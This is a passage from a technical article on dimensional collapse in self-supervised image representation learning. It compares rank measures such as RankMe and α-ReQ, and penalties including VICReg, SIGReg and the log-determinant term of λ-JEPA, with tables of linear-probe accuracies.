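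They also varied one setting at a time and picked the run with the highest RankMe. In *α-ReQ*, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022) had proposed a rival measure that fits a power law to the eigenvalues and uses the exponent α as the score. The table gives the probe accuracy of the runs that each method picked. "Labels" means selection by accuracy on ImageNet, including for the car dataset.

| Setting varied | ImageNet: labels | ImageNet: RankMe | ImageNet: α-ReQ | Car models: labels | Car models: RankMe |
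|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, learning rate | 68.6% | 68.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 55.7% |
| VICReg, covariance weight | 68.2% | 67.8% | 67.9% | 55.7% | 51.1% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 68.5% | 67.1% | 63.5% | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| DINO, temperature of the trained network | 72.4% | 72.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 66.0% |

Choosing the run with the highest RankMe score lowered accuracy by less than half a point on average on ImageNet, but by up to 4.6 points on photographs of car models. The run with the highest rank can therefore be a poor choice for a particular later task.

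Garrido and colleagues limit the comparison to runs of one method because methods with different ranks can perform almost equally well. They describe SimCLR's embeddings as low-rank, yet its best run scored 68.5% on ImageNet, almost the same as VICReg's best run. Even within one method, the experiment shows only a correlation. Changing the temperature changes the rank, but it also changes which negatives the loss emphasises, so either change could explain the difference in accuracy.

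The theoretical argument uses exact rank. A linear probe only combines the columns of the representation, so the rank of its predictions can exceed the representation's rank by at most one, from the constant term. If the correct labels vary in more directions than that, some error is unavoidable. The best possible training accuracy therefore rises with rank until the rank exceeds the number of classes. This is a reason to expect very low ranks to hurt on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but it does not apply directly to directions that are weak without being zero.

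### High rank with low accuracy

In the SimSiam experiments of Li, Efros and Pathak, the shape of the spectrum alone predicted accuracy only weakly. An August 2026 comparison, *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, gives clearer examples. It trained a very small vision Transformer on STL-10 for 200 epochs with different combinations of loss terms. All the runs below also learned to predict the representations of masked image patches. The rank is computed from the covariance eigenvalues of the 256-dimensional embeddings.

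| Term that matches views | Added penalty | Effective rank | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | None | 164.5 | 38.7% |
| Squared distance | SIGReg | 9.4 | 49.2% |
| Contrastive | None | 167.7 | 51.6% |
| Contrastive | SIGReg | 87.5 | 55.0% |
| Contrastive | RDMReg | 109.8 | 55.1% |
| Contrastive | VICReg's variance and covariance terms | 248.4 | 51.1% |

SIGReg pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, and RDMReg is a related method with a different target distribution. In the contrastive runs, SIGReg nearly halved the rank and raised accuracy by 3.4 points. VICReg's terms brought the rank close to its maximum, but accuracy fell by half a point. Across all twelve combinations of terms in the paper, the correlation between rank and accuracy is about 0.47.

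The first row is doubtful because the paper's text describes that run as collapsed to a low rank, which contradicts the 164.5 in its table. The contrastive rows don't have this problem.

These results are consistent with Garrido and colleagues' warning against comparing different losses by rank. They limit the use of rank as a target, because adding a penalty changes the loss and so makes the comparison invalid. The paper attributes the low accuracy with VICReg's terms to the covariance penalty, which it says removes correlations that the patch predictor creates. If so, the penalty itself lowers accuracy in a way that rank doesn't measure.

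The explicit penalty helped most in small batches. SIGReg raised accuracy by 8.6 points at batch size 128, 5.6 at 256 and 3.4 at 512. The paper attributes this to the contrastive term, whose repulsion weakens with fewer negatives.

### The case for an even spectrum

A probe can in principle amplify a weak direction. If a direction shrinks tenfold, ordinary least squares makes its coefficient ten times larger, and the predictions stay the same. Weakness reduces accuracy only when something keeps the coefficient from growing, such as a penalty on its size or a short training run. A probe trained by gradient descent on a squared loss learns each direction at a rate proportional to its variance, so it may never use the weakest ones.

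Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue in *LeJEPA* that embeddings should vary equally in all directions. They compare two sets of embeddings that span the same directions and have the same total variance, but only one set varies equally across those directions. If the probe has a penalty on its coefficients, there is always some task on which it is more biased with the uneven embeddings. Without the penalty, its coefficients have a higher total variance with the uneven embeddings.

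Suppose one set of embeddings has variance 1 along each of two directions, and another has variances 1.9 and 0.1. A penalised probe recovers a fraction $v/(v+\rho)$ of the part of the label along a direction with variance $v$, where $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty per example. With $\rho = 0.1$, the probe recovers 91% along either direction of the even embeddings. For the uneven embeddings, it recovers 95% along the strong direction and 50% along the weak one. The uneven embeddings are therefore much worse for a task that depends on the weak direction and slightly better for one that depends on the strong direction.

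The result on variance matters less in practice. The variance of a coefficient is proportional to $1/v$, where $v$ is the variance of its input, so the total variance of the coefficients is about five times higher for the uneven embeddings. But the prediction multiplies each coefficient by its input, so the factors of $v$ and $1/v$ cancel. For inputs like those in training, predictions are equally noisy for even and uneven embeddings.

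Nearest-neighbour and kernel probes use distances, so they cannot rescale directions in the embedding space. For these probes, Balestriero and LeCun prove that if total variance is fixed, a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions uniquely minimises the squared bias averaged over query points (for kernel probes, an upper bound on it). They present this distribution as the best choice when the later tasks are unknown, because it limits the worst case.

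### The case for an uneven spectrum

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that the argument holds only for the worst case over all tasks. Natural tasks have structure, and uneven embeddings can suit them better, as the 95% in the example suggests. A representation that is strong in the directions most tasks use could beat an even one on average while losing on a few tasks.

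According to Garrido and colleagues, the reasoning behind α-ReQ implies that accuracy should improve as α approaches 1, when the $k$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $1/k$. In 2,048 dimensions, the strongest direction would then hold 12% of the variance. RankMe instead gives its highest scores when α is near 0 and the spectrum is flat. In Garrido and colleagues' tests, accuracy did not rise as α approached 1, and on some datasets a lower α measured on the embeddings went with higher accuracy. Manna and colleagues cite work on language models in which a regulariser called I-STAR made the internal outputs less even and improved performance. That evidence comes from a different kind of network with a different training task.

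Losing a direction can also help outright when it carries only nuisance variation, such as lighting in a task about object types. Take a least-squares probe with $K$ Gaussian inputs, $N$ labelled examples and label noise of variance $\nu^2$. Estimating the coefficients adds an expected error of

$$\nu^2\,\frac{K}{N-K-1}$$

With 10,000 examples, the extra error is 26% of the noise variance for 2,048 directions and 2% for 200. If the other 1,848 directions carry no information about the label, dropping them removes most of the extra error. The formula does not depend on the directions' variances, so shrinking a useless direction does not help an unpenalised probe unless the direction vanishes. It does help a penalised probe, because that probe largely ignores weak directions.

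Das and Chaudhari's argument is mostly about the lengths of the embeddings, not the evenness of their spectrum. In a Gaussian with equal variances, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. The loss term that matches views works against this independence. If all views of image $i$ have length $\rho_i$ and their directions disagree by $D_i$, the term is proportional to $\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i$, which is lowest when the images with the most disagreement have the shortest embeddings. These tend to be ambiguous images, with small or partly hidden objects.

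Das and Chaudhari tested this by replacing SIGReg with separate penalties on the lengths of embeddings and the angles between them. On ImageNet-100, SIGReg reached 78.9%, while the new penalties reached 81.0%, or 80.0% with an added independence requirement. The better version also had the more even spectrum. They measured evenness with the participation ratio, $(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2/\sum_k \lambda_k^2$, which equals the number of directions when all the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ are equal. On 64-dimensional embeddings of Tiny-ImageNet, SIGReg's ratio rose from 22.6 to 40.0 during training, while theirs stayed between 49 and 53. Despite the title, their results favour spreading the variance more evenly than LeJEPA does, while letting ambiguous images have short embeddings.

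### How penalties act on weak directions

The growth law lets us compare how different explicit penalties raise the rank. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 and the network has end-to-end singular value $s$ along some direction, so the embedding variance there is $\lambda = s^2$. Two balanced layers multiply any push on $s$ from the loss by $2s$, because each layer's gradient passes through the other layer. The contrastive push of $xs$ therefore becomes $2xs^2$.

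**VICReg** penalises the covariance matrix $C$ of the $d$-dimensional embeddings with two terms:

$$v = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \max\big(0,\ 1 - \sqrt{C_{ii}}\big), \qquad c = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The variance term raises any coordinate whose standard deviation is below 1, and the covariance term removes correlations between coordinates. If a weak direction coincides with one coordinate, the variance term pushes $s$ up with constant strength until $s$ reaches 1. If the direction runs across several coordinates, the variance term may not act on it. For example, the variance term is zero for two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.99. The covariance term still pushes the weak direction, with strength $(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\,s$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the larger and smaller eigenvalues, so this push is proportional to $s$.

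**SIGReg**, the penalty in LeJEPA, projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions. It compares the characteristic function of each projection, the average of $e^{itz}$ over the projected values $z$, with that of a standard Gaussian. Balestriero and LeCun chose this test partly because its bounded gradients keep training stable. The bound also limits the gradient on weak directions. For Gaussian embeddings with variance $\lambda$ along a direction, the characteristic function is $e^{-\lambda t^2/2}$, and its slope in $\lambda$ stays finite as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Since $\lambda = s^2$, the gradient with respect to $s$ is again proportional to $s$ for small $s$.

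**The log-determinant penalty** in λ-JEPA, which Demirel and colleagues published in September 2026, has no such limit. The determinant of a covariance matrix is the product of its eigenvalues, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. For embeddings with mean $\mu$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(|\mu|^2 + \sum_k \big[\lambda_k - \log(\lambda_k + \epsilon) - 1\big]\Big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. The derivative of $-\log\lambda$ is $-1/\lambda$, so gradient descent pushes an eigenvalue of 1 upwards with strength 1, an eigenvalue of 0.01 with strength 100 and an eigenvalue of 0.0001 with strength 10,000. This reverses the growth law, in which the weakest directions receive the smallest push.

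With $\epsilon = 0$, the whole penalty pushes $s$ with strength $1/s - s$, and two balanced layers turn this into

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s\left(\frac{1}{s} - s\right) = 2(1 - s^2)$$

The factor of $s$ that slows weak directions cancels, so a direction starting at $s = 0.1$ reaches 0.5 in time 0.22, and one starting at 0.01 takes 0.27. Under the contrastive law with $x = 1$, the same growth takes 4 and 49. A positive $\epsilon$ restores the slowdown for directions with $s$ well below $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where the push is again proportional to $s$.

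| Term in the loss | Push on a small $s$ | Growth through two balanced layers |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, constant $x$ | Proportional to $s$ | Proportional to $s^2$ |
| VICReg, weak direction along one coordinate | Constant | Proportional to $s$ |
| VICReg, weak direction across coordinates | Proportional to $s$ | Proportional to $s^2$ |
| SIGReg, Gaussian embeddings | Proportional to $s$ | Proportional to $s^2$ |
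| Log-determinant | Proportional to $1/s$ | Constant |

These rates describe each term acting alone in a linear network, and the term that matches views will usually oppose the others. Unlike the softmax in InfoNCE, VICReg's terms and SIGReg still produce a gradient after the strong directions have separated all the inputs, so in the linear model the weak directions should grow late instead of getting stuck.

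In practice, SIGReg may not detect a weak direction. Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 embeddings that filled only part of a 64-dimensional space and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. SIGReg's statistical test accepted every batch that filled 48 dimensions as an isotropic Gaussian, and 90% of those that filled only 32. Each random projection mixes all the directions, so a missing direction changes it only slightly. When 48 dimensions are filled, the variance of the embeddings differs from one random projection to another, and the variance of those differences is 0.010, while sampling noise in a batch of 256 gives 0.008. Using more projections does not help, but a batch of 1,024 lowers the noise to 0.002, and the test then rejects the collapsed batches.

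### Variational SimCLR

Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025), in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, add a term that looks similar to the log-determinant penalty but acts on a different variance. In their variational SimCLR, the network gives each view a mean $\mu_i$ and a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each coordinate $i$. Training draws a random embedding from this distribution, scales it to length 1 and applies InfoNCE. The loss also includes

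$$\frac{1}{2d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_i^2\right)$$

which measures how far the distribution is from a standard Gaussian. After scaling, a standard Gaussian is uniform on the sphere, and Jeong and colleagues argue that this target encourages the network to use all the dimensions. They report less dimensional collapse than in SimCLR, and accuracy that matches or exceeds it on benchmarks including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

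The logarithm here keeps the noise of a single view from shrinking, but it does not push the means of different inputs apart. The term is lowest when every view has mean zero and noise variance 1. Every input would then have the same output distribution, so only InfoNCE preserves the differences between inputs. The $\mu_i^2$ part shrinks each coordinate of the mean in proportion to its size, much as weight decay shrinks weights.

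The noise also inflates the measured rank of the sampled embeddings. If the means have a variance of 0.0001 along some direction and the noise has a variance of 1, the sampled embeddings have a variance of about 1 along that direction, although it carries almost no information. The spectrum of the means is therefore a better test of whether the method prevents collapse.

### Raising the rank of the encoder

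VICReg, LeJEPA and most related methods apply their penalties to the projector's output (the embedding), but later tasks use the encoder's output (the representation). Demirel and colleagues found that VICReg, LeJEPA and VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA with a separate variance term, produced high-rank embeddings while their representations stayed low-rank, especially in LeJEPA and VISReg. In the SimCLR networks of Jing and colleagues, the embedding collapsed but the representation did not. With a nonlinear projector, either one can therefore collapse without the other, and a penalty on the embedding does not prevent the representation from collapsing.

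λ-JEPA applies the log-determinant penalty to both outputs. The λ in the name refers to the imbalance between adjacent layers, which the penalty and weight decay together drive to a fixed value in a linear network. Demirel and colleagues average the views of each image before computing the covariance, so that the penalty mainly rewards differences between images. They trained vision Transformers of two sizes, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, on ImageNet. After 100 epochs, linear probes gave these accuracies, where "transfer" is the average over eight other image datasets:

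| Method | ViT-S, ImageNet | ViT-S, transfer | ViT-B, ImageNet | ViT-B, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 62.5% | 68.7% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| VISReg | Not reported | Not reported | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| λ-JEPA | 69.7% | 77.6% | 74.2% | 80.9% |
| DINO | 70.0% | 75.7% | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| iBOT | 70.9% | 75.9% | 77.0% | 80.7% |

iBOT extends DINO by also predicting masked patches. λ-JEPA gained more on transfer than on ImageNet when set against DINO and iBOT, as one would expect if extra directions help mainly with tasks that differ from the training data. With 400 epochs, the ViT-B version reached 76.0% on ImageNet and 82.0% on transfer. VISReg reached 74.6% and 79.1% after the same number of epochs, and iBOT 78.5% and 83.2%.

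Part of the lead over LeJEPA may come from tuning. Das and Chaudhari trained a LeJEPA ViT-B for 100 epochs and reached 72.1%, 2.4 points above the baseline in the table. Their own method, which penalises only the embedding, reached 75.5% with the same network size and number of epochs, so a penalty on the encoder is not the only way to gain several points over LeJEPA.

Demirel and colleagues also put their loss into LeVJEPA, a version of LeJEPA for video, without changing the network or the optimiser. The largest gains were on Something-Something-v2, a dataset of short clips in which the order of events matters. The ViT-B network reached 43.9% after 240 epochs, against 30.4% for LeVJEPA, and 48.3% after 1,085 epochs, against 40.4%. On Kinetics-400, a dataset of human actions, the longer run reached 45.7%, against 44.6%. On single ImageNet images it did worse, at 57.1% against 61.0%.

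The probes in these video comparisons differ. Demirel and colleagues probed a single summary output, which their penalty acts on directly, while LeVJEPA's Kinetics score comes from probing the average of all patch outputs. When they also probed the average, λ-JEPA scored 43.4% on Kinetics, slightly below LeVJEPA.

Their experiments on ImageNet-100 better isolate the penalty's effect. They added the penalty on the encoder's output to six existing methods, including SimCLR, VICReg, DINO and BYOL, and left each loss and training recipe otherwise unchanged. RankMe and nearest-neighbour accuracy rose substantially in all six. Linear probe accuracy also rose, though less for VICReg. The embeddings changed much less than the representations.

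Two views of the same image generally became less similar in the representation after the penalty, so the gains did not come from removing nuisance variation. Demirel and colleagues compared the variation between views along each direction with the variation between images. They argue that too little variation between views means the encoder has discarded information that some tasks need, and that too much obscures the differences between images. In λ-JEPA, the class averages became easier to separate for 96 of the 100 classes, while sensitivity to the choice of view rose for some classes and fell for others.

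The penalty also includes the term $|\mu|^2$, which removes any large offset that all representations share. Before the penalty, different images had very similar representations, which suggests a large offset. Such an offset lowers RankMe, so some of the gains in RankMe and nearest-neighbour accuracy could come from centring the representations rather than strengthening weak directions. Adding only the mean term to the same six methods would separate the two effects.
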